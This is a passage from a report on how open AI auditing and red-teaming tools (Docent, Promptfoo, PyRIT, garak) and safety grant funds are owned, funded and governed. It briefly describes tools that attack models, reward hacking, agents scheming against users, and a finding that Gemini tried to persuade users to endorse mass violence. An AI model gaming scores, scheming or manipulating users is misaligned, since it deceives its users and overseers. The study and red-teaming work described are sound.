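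### A researcher with sensitive data

Some transcripts shouldn't leave the organisation that made them. Transcripts from a test of biological knowledge may contain dangerous instructions, and those from a study of chatbots and mental health may contain private conversations. A researcher with early access to a model may have signed an agreement not to share the model's outputs.

In June 2025 such a researcher could follow the instructions in Transluce's *Self-host Docent* and run everything on a private machine. The instructions were still there in April 2026, but by July Transluce had replaced them with a notice that self-hosting was "not a generally supported path today" and that its engineers were concentrating on the hosted version. In *Self-hosting*, Transluce invited people with sensitive data to contact it about a deployment.

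This invitation is also open to academics whose data can't go on Transluce's servers, and Transluce may well help them, perhaps at a discount. But they have to negotiate privately and can't plan a project around that help until Transluce agrees to the terms, whereas anyone can start using Inspect without asking the British government.

The researcher can also try self-hosting without help. The code is public, and Transluce still explains how to connect the client to a private server, which enterprise customers also need to do. With the original instructions, someone used to Docker, a program for running packaged software, could get Docent working within minutes. Keeping it working is harder, because every update may change the database or the settings, and Transluce has not promised to help when something breaks.

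Even then, the transcripts may not stay private. Docent needs a language model to read them, and the settings described in Transluce's *Environment Variables* include keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A self-hosted copy that uses one of these keys sends the text to that company. To keep the transcripts in-house, the researcher would have to connect Docent to a model on local hardware, which takes more technical work and probably gives worse results.

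Transluce also lets users download a "judge", a model with scoring instructions, and run it on their own computers with their own keys. This is only a partial solution because, in Transluce's example, the judge runs locally but the transcript comes from Docent's server, where the user has already uploaded it. Transluce no longer recommends writing the instructions by hand, so the feature may get less attention in future.

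The cheapest option is to remove sensitive passages before uploading. That can work for names and addresses, but it works badly when the researcher needs to study the dangerous passage itself.

### If the hosted version closed

If Docent's servers were switched off, users would keep only the data they had already saved. With some warning, they could save most of their data. Docent lets them download transcripts, with the information attached to them, up to 10,000 rows at a time. They can also retrieve the labels and comments that people have added.

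If Docent closed, the harm to published research would be greater. Users can make a collection public and link to individual transcripts, so readers can check the evidence behind a claim. Those links would stop working unless Transluce or someone else kept the pages online. Researchers who rely on them should also deposit a copy of the transcripts in a permanent archive.

Anyone who wanted to continue the service would have to run all of its parts. Transluce's *Self-host Docent* describes a server that handles requests, a worker for long jobs, a web interface, a database for the transcripts, and Redis, which Docent uses to queue jobs. The new operator would also need accounts with model providers, backups, user support, and someone to handle security problems. A volunteer project might not want to be responsible for other people's confidential transcripts.

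Users' Analysis Plans would still be readable Python scripts. But they send their queries to Docent's server, so they could not run without a replacement server.

Forking Docent therefore takes much more work than forking Inspect, which each user already runs independently. Existing Inspect installations would keep running if AISI stopped work on the tool, but most Docent users would lose access at once if Transluce closed the hosted version, even though the code would remain public. Enterprise customers would be better off because Docent already runs in their own cloud accounts. Anyone who wanted to start a public replacement would urgently need to check the licence for the server code.

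### Whose needs come first

The documentation suggests that paying customers have considerable influence over what Transluce builds. Between July and November 2026, Transluce added details of Microsoft sign-in, automated accounts and audit exports to its notice on self-hosting, but its advice for users without an enterprise contract stayed the same. Its engineers were willing to support Docent outside Transluce's own servers for enterprises with a contract.

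Transluce has also changed how it presents Docent. In May 2026 it described Docent as a set of tools to summarise, group and search transcripts. By June, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* said Docent would help people "understand and improve your agents". It listed uses such as adjusting an agent's instructions and comparing versions of a model during training, which are mainly jobs for companies that build AI products. Auditors also care about another use it mentioned, catching reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

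Still, much of the recent work benefits all of Docent's users. Analysis Plans weren't in the documentation's index in May, but by August they had become the main way to use Docent, and Transluce doesn't reserve them for enterprise customers. A company that wants to know why its agent fails needs much the same software as a researcher who wants to know whether a model cheats. Their interests differ mainly over where the software runs and who can get help with it.

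Transluce has a good case for supporting one main version of Docent. A self-hosted copy can fail because of the user's database, network, operating system or an old version of Docent, and a developer may spend a day on a fault that affects one person. A fix to the hosted version reaches all of its users at once. People without servers or technical staff, including many students and journalists, can use Docent only because somebody else runs it. If the hosted version covers most users, as Transluce says, a small team will probably help more people by concentrating on it.

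The users left out are unusual, though, and some of them matter a great deal for oversight, because tests of the most dangerous capabilities produce the most sensitive transcripts. A government tester can probably get a private installation, and a large AI company certainly can, but an independent academic doing similar work may not have the budget or the contacts.

Users of Docent's hosted version also can't choose when to upgrade, because they get whichever version Transluce is running. With Inspect, someone halfway through a long study can stay on the old version. Transluce has kept some older features for people who already depend on them, including its earlier method of grouping results, but it decides how long to keep them.

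Langfuse, a company that makes a similar tool for recording and evaluating what AI applications do, takes a middle course. According to Langfuse's *Open Source*, anyone can run all its main features on their own servers under the MIT licence. Companies that host it themselves pay for extras such as audit logs and rules on how long to keep data. Transluce has built similar extras and could charge for them while supporting a basic version that researchers run themselves.

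That would still take staff time, because people who run the free version also ask for help. It would take less time to update the old instructions and publish them with a warning that Transluce won't answer questions about them. Some users would ask anyway, but researchers with technical skills and sensitive data could get started without negotiating.

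## Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak: tools that companies own

Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit, but other companies have kept control of their open testing tools. Microsoft develops PyRIT, NVIDIA develops garak, and OpenAI bought the startup behind Promptfoo in March 2026. People use all three to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. The tools are free and permissively licensed, but in each case a company that sells AI products controls the main version.

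### How OpenAI came to own Promptfoo

Developers use Promptfoo to test software that relies on a language model, such as a customer service chatbot. They write inputs and the criteria for a good answer. Promptfoo runs the inputs through one or more models and shows the results side by side. It can also try attacks, for example to see whether a chatbot leaks private data.

One of Promptfoo's founders built the first version on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The tool appeared in May 2023, and Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it the following year. The company had large businesses as customers and raised more than $23 million from investors, including $18.4 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. By the time of its sale to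 OpenAI, the company had 23 staff, and its founders said more than 350,000 developers had used the tool.

Venture capital paid for a much larger team at Promptfoo than Inspect Evals ever had. But venture investors eventually want their money back, usually through a sale or a stock market listing, so a tool they fund is likely to change owners. OpenAI bought Promptfoo less than three years after the tool's first release and did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek and Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) both cite the data company PitchBook for Promptfoo's earlier valuation, but one gives $86 million and the other $119 million.

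OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and said it would keep developing the open-source project. The deal still had to close, but a week later Promptfoo's developers added a note to the project's front page saying that Promptfoo had joined OpenAI.

OpenAI pledged on X to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence, The Next Web reported. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention competitors' models. Neither promise has an end date or a way for users to enforce it. The MIT licence protects the versions already published, but OpenAI could choose different terms for its future work.

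### Promptfoo since the purchase

The promises have held so far. In April 2026 Promptfoo's front page still showed the MIT licence and offered comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In November the licence was the same, and the project's description still named Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to *promptfoo/promptfoo*, a page on Trendshift, which tracks open-source projects.

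Work on the code did not slow either. The front page showed 8,187 commits, or saved changes, on 17 April, and Ecosyste.ms counted 8,907 around 10 June. That is about 13 new commits a day, compared with an average of 12 over the previous year. Between 6 September and 5 November the maintainers merged 985 pull requests, about 16 a day. They merged 98 on one day and one on several others, so many were probably small or automatic updates.

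We can't tell from these counts whether competitors' models get the same attention as OpenAI's. A better test would be how many days Promptfoo takes to support a new model after its launch. Promptfoo (2025) provides a baseline from before the sale. The release of 24 November 2025 added Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If Promptfoo now supported new OpenAI models on launch day and Claude models two weeks later, the founders would technically be keeping their promise, but the tool would be less useful for comparing the two.

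### PyRIT and garak

Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024. A tester gives it a target and a set of harmful prompts. PyRIT can write more prompts like them, score the replies and change tactics in response, and it saves the exchanges for later study. Munoz and Minnich (2024), of Microsoft's AI red team, say it does not depend on any particular model or platform. Microsoft said it released PyRIT because sharing such tools "raises all boats", according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's red team also needs software like this, so the company has a reason to maintain PyRIT even if few outsiders use it.

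garak is a scanner that tests a model for many known weaknesses. Its "probes" send the model troublesome inputs, and its "detectors" look for signs of failure in the replies, such as leaked data. It began in 2023 in its founder's personal GitHub account, leondz, and later moved to NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also packages garak for NeMo Evaluator, its own system for testing models. In NVIDIA's *garak*, the project's website, the developers say that many companies have built successful products on the tool, so NVIDIA isn't the only business that would miss it.

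### What the repositories show

| | Promptfoo | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | Microsoft | NVIDIA |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Latest release found | 0.121.13, 28 May 2026 | 1.1.0, listed in October 2026 | 0.15.0, listed in May 2026 |
| Work by insiders | Two founders made 62% of all commits up to June 2026 | Microsoft staff made at least 19% of commits in the year to May 2025, and probably about two-thirds | People with special access opened 71% of pull requests counted by August 2025 |
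| Average time to close an issue | 6 days | 16 days | 3 months |
| Average time to close a pull request | 2 days | 5 days | 17 days |

The release numbers for Promptfoo come from Ecosyste.ms, and those for PyRIT from Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* on the Python Package Index. Those for garak come from Cankurt's *Garak*, a security reviewer's page and the weakest of these sources. The closing times are Ecosyste.ms averages over one year, ending in June 2026 for Promptfoo, September 2025 for PyRIT and August 2025 for garak.

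The listings don't show who employs each contributor, so the staff shares are estimates. Promptfoo's two founders made 5,482 of its 8,907 commits, and recognisable automated accounts made another 1,541. The remaining 21% includes commits by the startup's other employees, so the share from outsiders is smaller. Most of the commits predate the sale, and Ecosyste.ms doesn't divide the latest year's commits by person.

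Ecosyste.ms lists the username and email address of each PyRIT contributor. Ten accounts with Microsoft's name in either made 84 of the 442 commits, or 19%. Two of them were among the six busiest contributors. If the other four of those six also worked for Microsoft, as seems likely, the company's share of commits was at least 67%.

The garak figure relies on GitHub's labels for people with extra rights in a project, who aren't necessarily NVIDIA employees. In an older count by Ecosyste.ms, one person had made about 74% of garak's 1,287 commits. If that person left, NVIDIA could lose much of what it knows about garak. Inspect similarly depends heavily on JJ Allaire.

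The closing times can't be used to rank how well the three companies treat outsiders. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats* lists 318 issues, 262 of them opened by garak's founder. Many of these may be notes for future work, which can stay open for months without anyone waiting for an answer. Three of PyRIT's busiest developers opened 100 of the 180 issues counted in its latest year. Only 88 of the 180 had closed, and the average closing time excludes the other 92.

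Promptfoo's figure is more useful because 66 different accounts opened its 89 issues, so most of the issues probably came from outsiders. But the listing is incomplete, and only the last three months of the year fall after the sale to OpenAI, so the figure can't show whether users now wait longer than before.

garak offers some evidence that a corporate owner doesn't have to drive contributors away. When the project was in its founder's account, people without special access opened 16 of the 138 pull requests that Ecosyste.ms counted, or 12%. Under NVIDIA they opened 51 of 176, or 29%. garak was becoming better known anyway, so NVIDIA may not deserve the credit.

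Microsoft also asks for help with PyRIT. The developers labeled 62 of the 180 issues "help wanted" and 41 as suitable for newcomers. Inspect Evals, by contrast, now takes code only from contributors approved in advance.

### What a company can give and take away

A large company can pay engineers for years without applying for grants. It can also offer services that a small nonprofit would struggle to provide. For instance, anyone who finds a security flaw in PyRIT can report it privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which also handles flaws in Microsoft's other products.

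This support lasts as long as the tool is useful to the business. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product (*Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI, 2026). Evals ran on OpenAI's platform, and customers who wanted to keep their tests had to recreate them elsewhere. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo and explained how to move. The decision was good for Promptfoo, because OpenAI now has customers who depend on it. But it also showed that OpenAI can drop a testing product when its plans change, and that users have no say in the decision.

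OpenAI is unlikely to shut Promptfoo down soon after buying it. A more realistic danger is that OpenAI puts the best new features into Frontier, which businesses pay for, and gives the free version little more than bug fixes. Promptfoo had paying customers before the sale, so it already had some reason to favor paid features. But the startup also depended on developers liking the free tool, while OpenAI has many other ways to find customers.

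Owners also make ordinary engineering decisions that create work for outsiders. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers rewrote large parts of PyRIT for version 0.10.0, and people who had built software on the old structure had to adapt it. Microsoft promised to follow a deprecation strategy in future, which normally means warning users before removing a feature. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, which looked for gaps in how PyRIT tests AI agents. Microsoft decides whether to fill any gaps in the main version.

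Users who object to an owner's decisions can fork any of the three tools. Promptfoo had about 2,800 forks on GitHub by November 2026, but people routinely fork a project just to propose a change, so the count is little evidence of whether anyone could replace OpenAI. A serious replacement would need staff, and the two people who wrote most of Promptfoo went to OpenAI. Ten engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year, about four times as much as the full team that Arcadia wanted for Inspect Evals. The new project would also have to build its own reputation. Microsoft's trademark rules, for example, forbid a modified version of PyRIT from implying that Microsoft sponsors it.

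### Comparing rivals and testing one's own product

When a model developer owns a tool, the most harm comes when people use it to compare that developer's models with its rivals'. If a researcher used Promptfoo to show that GPT-6 Astra resisted more attacks than Claude, readers would have reason to ask who wrote the attacks. The owner could leave out attacks that work on its own models, deliberately or not. The same risk applied to Petri's scenarios when Anthropic owned them.

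Small defaults matter too. Promptfoo's quick-start instructions use an example OpenAI key, which is harmless and may well predate the sale. It would matter more if an OpenAI model graded the answers by default, for the same reason that the choice of judge matters in Petri. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing their own attacks and choosing their own graders, but then they are using Promptfoo mainly to send prompts and collect replies, which other tools can also do.

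Companies choosing which model to buy have a similar problem. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra, predicts that businesses using several developers' models may see Promptfoo as biased and turn to independent vendors. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, not a finding about customers who have left. Promptfoo still describes itself as used by Anthropic, but it used the same phrase before Anthropic's competitor bought the tool.

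The conflict is less direct for garak. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, and its customers include many of the companies whose models garak tests. So it has less to gain from making one company's models look worse than another's, though it might not want to embarrass a large customer. Microsoft sells AI products that compete with other companies', so a comparison made with PyRIT's built-in prompts raises some of the same doubts as one made with Promptfoo's.

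Ownership matters least when a business tests its own product. A bank can write its own test for whether its chatbot reveals account details, and it will recognise a leak. If the bank runs the same test before and after each update, any bias in the tool is likely to affect both results in much the same way. Promptfoo runs these tests on the user's computer, although the prompts go to whichever company supplies the model.

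Some risk remains if the bank's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI would then own both the model and the tool used to find its faults. The bank can cheaply run garak or PyRIT on the same chatbot to check for faults that Promptfoo missed.

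## Grant funds that pool money from developers, governments and foundations

A developer that pays an auditor directly can press for changes to the work, or stop paying when it dislikes the results. In a grant fund, several organisations pay into one pool, and an intermediary chooses the projects and deals with the recipients. How much this protects recipients depends on whether contributors help choose the projects, who can end a grant, and what the fund publishes. The AI Safety Fund and AISI's Alignment Project both combine money from developers and other sources. Both were set up to support new research, and none of the awards described in their announcements is clearly for maintaining an existing tool.

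### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Two individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, also contributed, as did two charities, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The announcement doesn't break the total down by contributor.

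The companies had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House earlier that year, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (2023) describes the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new evaluations and new red-teaming methods.

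For its first round, in April 2024, the fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. Grantees therefore couldn't use the money to test a model before release, when a bad result might still delay the launch.

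For its second round, the fund issued an open call in late 2024 for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 recipients, who shared over $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. Judging by their titles, seven of the 11 projects are for evaluations, benchmarks or red-teaming. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research's grant is instead for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, or secretly working against their users.

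The announcement came about a year after the call for proposals, although recipients may have heard sooner. A university can plan around that wait, but Arcadia Impact could not have, because it needed money for Inspect Evals within a three-month contract.

### From an outside administrator to the developers' association

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Developers had a say from the beginning, because the fund's advisory committee included experts from AI companies as well as independent experts and people experienced in making grants. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the Institute also promised to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

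The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund after the Meridian Institute announced its closure in June 2025. An older version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently". In the current version, the Forum says it has managed the fund directly since Meridian's announcement. A notice on an unofficial copy of the fund's old website presents the Forum's close connection to leading developers as an advantage of the change in management.

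Having the Forum run the fund may be an advantage for some purposes. People who talk to developers every week probably know which safety problems are urgent and may be able to help researchers get technical information. The Forum also kept the fund going after its administrator closed. But a company that wanted a proposal rejected would now only have to persuade its own association, rather than an outside body as before.

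These facts don't show that the companies chose the 11 recipients. The Forum says the proposals went through a "rigorous review process", but it doesn't name the reviewers or say whether Meridian made the decisions before it closed. Researchers submitted their proposals while Meridian was in charge, and the results came out six months after it announced its closure, so either organisation could have had the final say. A list of the reviewers' employers would help show whether the companies influenced the choice, as would a rule on whether member companies can veto a project.

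The Forum published the recipients' names and project titles but not the size of each grant. If the fund started with little more than $10 million, it had less than about $5 million left after the second round, even before subtracting the first round's grants. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

Pooling can also make the source of money harder to see. FAR.AI, one of the 11 recipients, says it relies on philanthropic funding to protect its independence. Its grant came from a fund with charitable aims and several charitable donors, but companies whose models FAR.AI tests also contributed to the fund.

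### Who chose the Alignment Project's grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, alongside public bodies and philanthropic funders. In February 2026, new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, or 21% of the total.

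According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the funding round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in 13 applications. AISI later said the round had awarded over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

The selection had four steps, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out for applicants:

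1. AISI's "research sponsors" judged the short first proposals.
2. The sponsors helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans over several weeks.
3. A separate panel assessed the full applications. Sponsors could not sit on it, because they might favour projects they had worked on.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

These steps separate the people who coached applicants from the people who judged them, but they don't separate the contributors from the judges. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and AWS were already backers when AISI wrote this, so both were allowed to score applications. The guidance doesn't specify whether either company did so, or how much weight the board would have given a company's scores.

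OpenAI has a better claim to have stayed out of project selection. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could afford. The dates support this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI announced OpenAI's contribution four months later. But OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and it doesn't say who decided which extra projects its money would cover. Under the same rules, OpenAI could score applications in any later round, because it would be a backer from the start. Another backer, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant.

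Funders can also regain a direct link to recipients after selection, because the funding agreement is between the recipient's organisation and the "funder(s)". UK AISI's *How to apply* warns that funders other than AISI may set different terms. If a recipient can't finish a project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Limits on publication also depend on the funder. A researcher could therefore apply to a government programme and end up with a contract from an AI developer. Anyone planning to test that developer's models should find out before signing whether the developer can delay or block publication.

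Companies that apply may receive an investment in exchange for shares, while universities and nonprofits get grants. One of the fund's backers could then own part of a startup with an open auditing tool, as investors owned part of Promptfoo before OpenAI bought it.

Expert advisers can have conflicts of interest too. UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, among the advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, received one of the 60 grants. AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but it didn't explain in its award announcement how it handled this one. The advisers may have had no part in choosing the grants.

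Some of the outside criticism was about infrastructure. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, who welcomed the money but warned against depending on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the project's researchers get computing power from AWS and might find it inconvenient to lose.

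Having more contributors did not guarantee *The Alignment Project* another funding round. UK AISI said in February that applications would reopen in the summer, but by August its page for the project said that they were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI still expected to run other academic grants.

### Why a maintainer would struggle to qualify

The Alignment Project could, in principle, fund a tool like Inspect Evals. Its grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Arcadia's full team cost about £90,000 for three months. The grants can cover engineers' pay, and recipients may submit code as their finished work.

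An application must pass all five of AISI's criteria, including innovation, which requires a proposal to show originality and "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". Repairing a test after a library changes is incremental by almost any definition. Arcadia might have had more success proposing a new method of detecting faulty tests, for example, and fixing bugs along the way. That would pay for some maintenance, but the maintainers would have to keep coming up with new research to justify the funding.

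The financial rules are also awkward for maintainers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* assumes that projects last four to six months, although AISI told applicants that projects funded by other backers could run for up to two years. Recipients are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, so a small nonprofit has to pay its engineers before the grant money arrives. The guidance also excludes contingency costs, so maintainers can't set money aside for unexpected breakages, even though they can be fairly sure that something will break during the grant.

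These rules are reasonable for a fund meant to find new ideas in alignment research, and UK AISI pays for maintenance in other ways, through its own staff and its contract for Inspect Evals. But its earlier appeal to outside developers also emphasized new work. In November 2024, it offered a bounty for novel evaluations and new agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

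### $63,000 for a public dashboard

Smaller funds can pay for shared infrastructure that large research programmes overlook. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a pooled fund for global catastrophic risks. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totalling about $1.16 million. The smallest, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members. Its hosts are the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh.

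The EvalEval coalition wants to make test results easier to compare. Developers and researchers publish results in many formats and often don't record the conditions of the test, so the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. EvalEval created a standard format for this information, which the US government's testers at CAISI have adopted. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where people can read and compare the results.

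Anthony Duong estimated $15,000 a month for his own work on Inspect. At that rate, the $63,000 grant would pay one engineer for about four months, which may be enough to build a dashboard. Once the dashboard is online, somebody will have to add new models, correct mistakes and update the format, and Founders Pledge doesn't mention any money for that work.

Founders Pledge gave much more, $500,000, to FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, and Google reduced the behaviour after FAR.AI told the company. Google contributes to the AI Safety Fund, which has also supported FAR.AI, so at least one of the fund's grantees has published an embarrassing result about a contributor. Founders Pledge doesn't date the finding, though, and FAR.AI may have published it before receiving the fund's money.

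Another of the five grants gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 for polling and communications in support of the UK's AI safety institutions, including AISI. Founders Pledge argued that defending these institutions would cost far less than rebuilding them. If the campaign helped protect AISI's budget, it would also help protect the salaries of Inspect's maintainers.

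### How many grants pay for upkeep

Published descriptions cover 21 awards from these three funders: all 11 in the AI Safety Fund's second round, all five from Founders Pledge, and five Alignment Project grants. AISI described three of the Alignment Project grants in its announcement. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the other two, which fund a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system and a study of the data needed to learn people's preferences.

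| | New research or evaluations | New public display of results | Policy and coordination | Upkeep of existing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment Project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Founders Pledge, first half of 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The count leaves out 55 of the Alignment Project's 60 awards and all of the AI Safety Fund's first round, so it may have missed upkeep grants. AISI chose its three examples to show the programme's range, so they aren't a random sample. Some grants may also pay for maintenance that isn't mentioned in their titles or short summaries. For example, a team with $455,000 for new cybersecurity tests may well spend part of it fixing the older software those tests run on. But a funder that wanted to support upkeep would probably say so, and none of the 21 descriptions mentions it.

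One of the Founders Pledge grants had a similar aim, giving Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, $301,600 to keep coordination groups running across about 130 organisations. Other organisations had handed over two of those groups because they could not sustain them. Founders Pledge accepted that everyone benefited from the groups and that no single organisation could keep them going alone. The same argument applies to an open auditing tool, and the grant would have paid for Arcadia's full team for more than half a year.

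Grants for upkeep do exist elsewhere. Manifund's regrantors paid for Inspect Evals' maintainers in October 2025, and one regrantor gave Transluce $10,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of large donors, describes some of its grants as general support, which recipients can usually spend on maintenance. It also names the donors behind each grant, so readers can see which organisations Jaan Tallinn, who also gives through the AI Safety Fund, meant his money for.

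## What older open-source projects show about money and upkeep

Most open auditing tools are less than four years old, so it's too early to tell from them which kinds of funding last. By contrast, scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning methods for tasks such as predicting prices or grouping customers, has been public since 2010. French public bodies, companies and individual donors have all paid for it. Researchers have also studied hundreds of other open-source projects to see what happened when donations began.

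### Who has paid for scikit-learn

*Public-private funding models in open source software development* (Osborne, 2024) draws on 25 interviews, held between November 2021 and April 2023, with scikit-learn's maintainers and funders. Osborne also visited the team's office in Paris and read unpublished documents about its government grant. Only three company sponsors and two officials took part, so the study mostly gives the maintainers' side. The project's community manager reviewed the findings, which probably reduced factual errors but may have softened some criticism.

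| Source | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Inria, a public research institute | About €1.5 million over 13 years | Salaries, research grants, offices, computing and events |
| Companies in a consortium, from 2018 | €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 each per year | Maintenance, with a voice for the companies on two committees |
| Companies sponsoring a maintainer | No figure given | Agreed features, such as Nvidia's project to run scikit-learn on its chips |
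| Small donations | No figure given | Marketing, events and an internship |
| French government | €32 million, announced in November 2021 | Expanding scikit-learn and building related tools |

Inria's contribution averages about €115,000 a year, not much more than one company's top-level membership. But Inria paid from the start, before the consortium existed, and funded people to work on scikit-learn full time. According to scikit-learn's list of past sponsors, Inria funded three developers in turn between 2010 and 2017. Columbia University funded another from 2016 to 2020, and the University of Sydney funded a fifth from 2017 to 2021. One developer, Thomas Fan, had funding from a foundation grant and later from a software company. Each arrangement ended within about five years, but by the late 2010s several overlapped, so the work continued when one ended.

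The government's €32 million was more than 20 times what Inria had spent. Maintainers told Osborne that a grant of this size let them plan hiring and new features years ahead. The grant also came with political aims. Officials first asked the team to expand into deep learning, to give France its own alternative to the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused because deep learning was outside their expertise, and the officials accepted this. The maintainers also insisted on enough money for maintenance. A harder condition to meet was that the team had to build free data analysis tools without competing with French companies that sold such tools.

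The finance ministry's approval took months. One official explained that the government wanted a measurable return, which is hard to show for software that nobody buys. By Osborne's last interview, 17 months after the announcement, no money had arrived. scikit-learn could wait because it had other funders, but the maintainers worried that a similar delay could end a project with less funding.

### How the maintainers limited sponsors' influence

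Companies in the consortium can propose work through a technical committee, which helps plan the project's development. The committee can't overrule the maintainers when the maintainers broadly agree. If there is a vote, a two-thirds majority of the maintainers decides.

Sponsors have some influence. Several wanted help with running machine-learning models in everyday business use, so the maintainers held a workshop on it, but the team kept the right to decide whether to build anything. Another sponsor asked for documentation changes that two maintainers considered free advertising and found unacceptable. Such disputes were rare, though an earlier one had ended a company's membership.

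The rule probably worked partly because no company paid for everything. Maintainers can more easily refuse a sponsor whose departure would cost them €50,000 than one who pays all their salaries. François Goupil, the community manager, welcomed the French government's requirement to find matching funds because he thought it would be dangerous to depend entirely on either companies or the state.

Goupil also told Osborne that companies could create work for the maintainers by sending code changes and bug reports, which were useful but took time to read. Google employees made up 3.7% of the people who had proposed code changes, the largest share of any company, but Google had not directly funded the project. Goupil would rather companies like Google paid for a maintainer.

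### From a public institute to a company

The French government also wanted a plan for the work to support itself, with private investment. Varoquaux, one of scikit-learn's founders, admits in *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl* that this was not his strength. He set up a company called Probabl with Yann Lechelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Inria's whole scikit-learn team moved there in February 2024.

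Probabl plans to earn money from support contracts and from features that large organisations need, such as access control, much as Transluce does with Docent. Varoquaux promised not to hold back parts of scikit-learn for paying customers. Probabl's board has separate seats for outside investors, for founders and employees, and for public institutions, so that no group can easily take over.

In October 2025 Probabl raised €13 million, bringing its total funding to €18.5 million, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed* (2025). The French state and Inria own shares. Lechelle said the company would not change scikit-learn's licence, and that many private investors had stayed away because they expected political complications. Probabl's first paid product was still in testing, so the company had not yet shown that sales could cover the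 maintainers' salaries.

scikit-learn's *Institutional support* describes Inria as the project's main support for a good decade. The project has therefore outlasted its largest employer's direct involvement, but Inria helped to plan the move and kept a stake. A funder that simply stopped paying would be a harder test.

The move also combined roles that different organisations had held. Probabl now employs eight full-time core maintainers and manages the whole sponsorship programme, according to scikit-learn. Osborne finished interviewing before this happened. The maintainers may still vote as they did then, but many of them now share an employer that has investors to satisfy.

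### Small donations rarely pay for an engineer

Few projects are backed by a national research institute, and many ask users for donations instead. Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *How to Not Get Rich*, searched nearly 78 million GitHub repositories as they stood in May 2019 and found 25,885 that asked for donations.

Of the 817 JavaScript packages that used Patreon or Open Collective, two donation services that publish their figures, 70% had received donations in the previous nine months. The median was $55. A few received far more, up to $589,382, but only 5% received more than $1,000 a month, which is well below a software engineer's salary in most rich countries.

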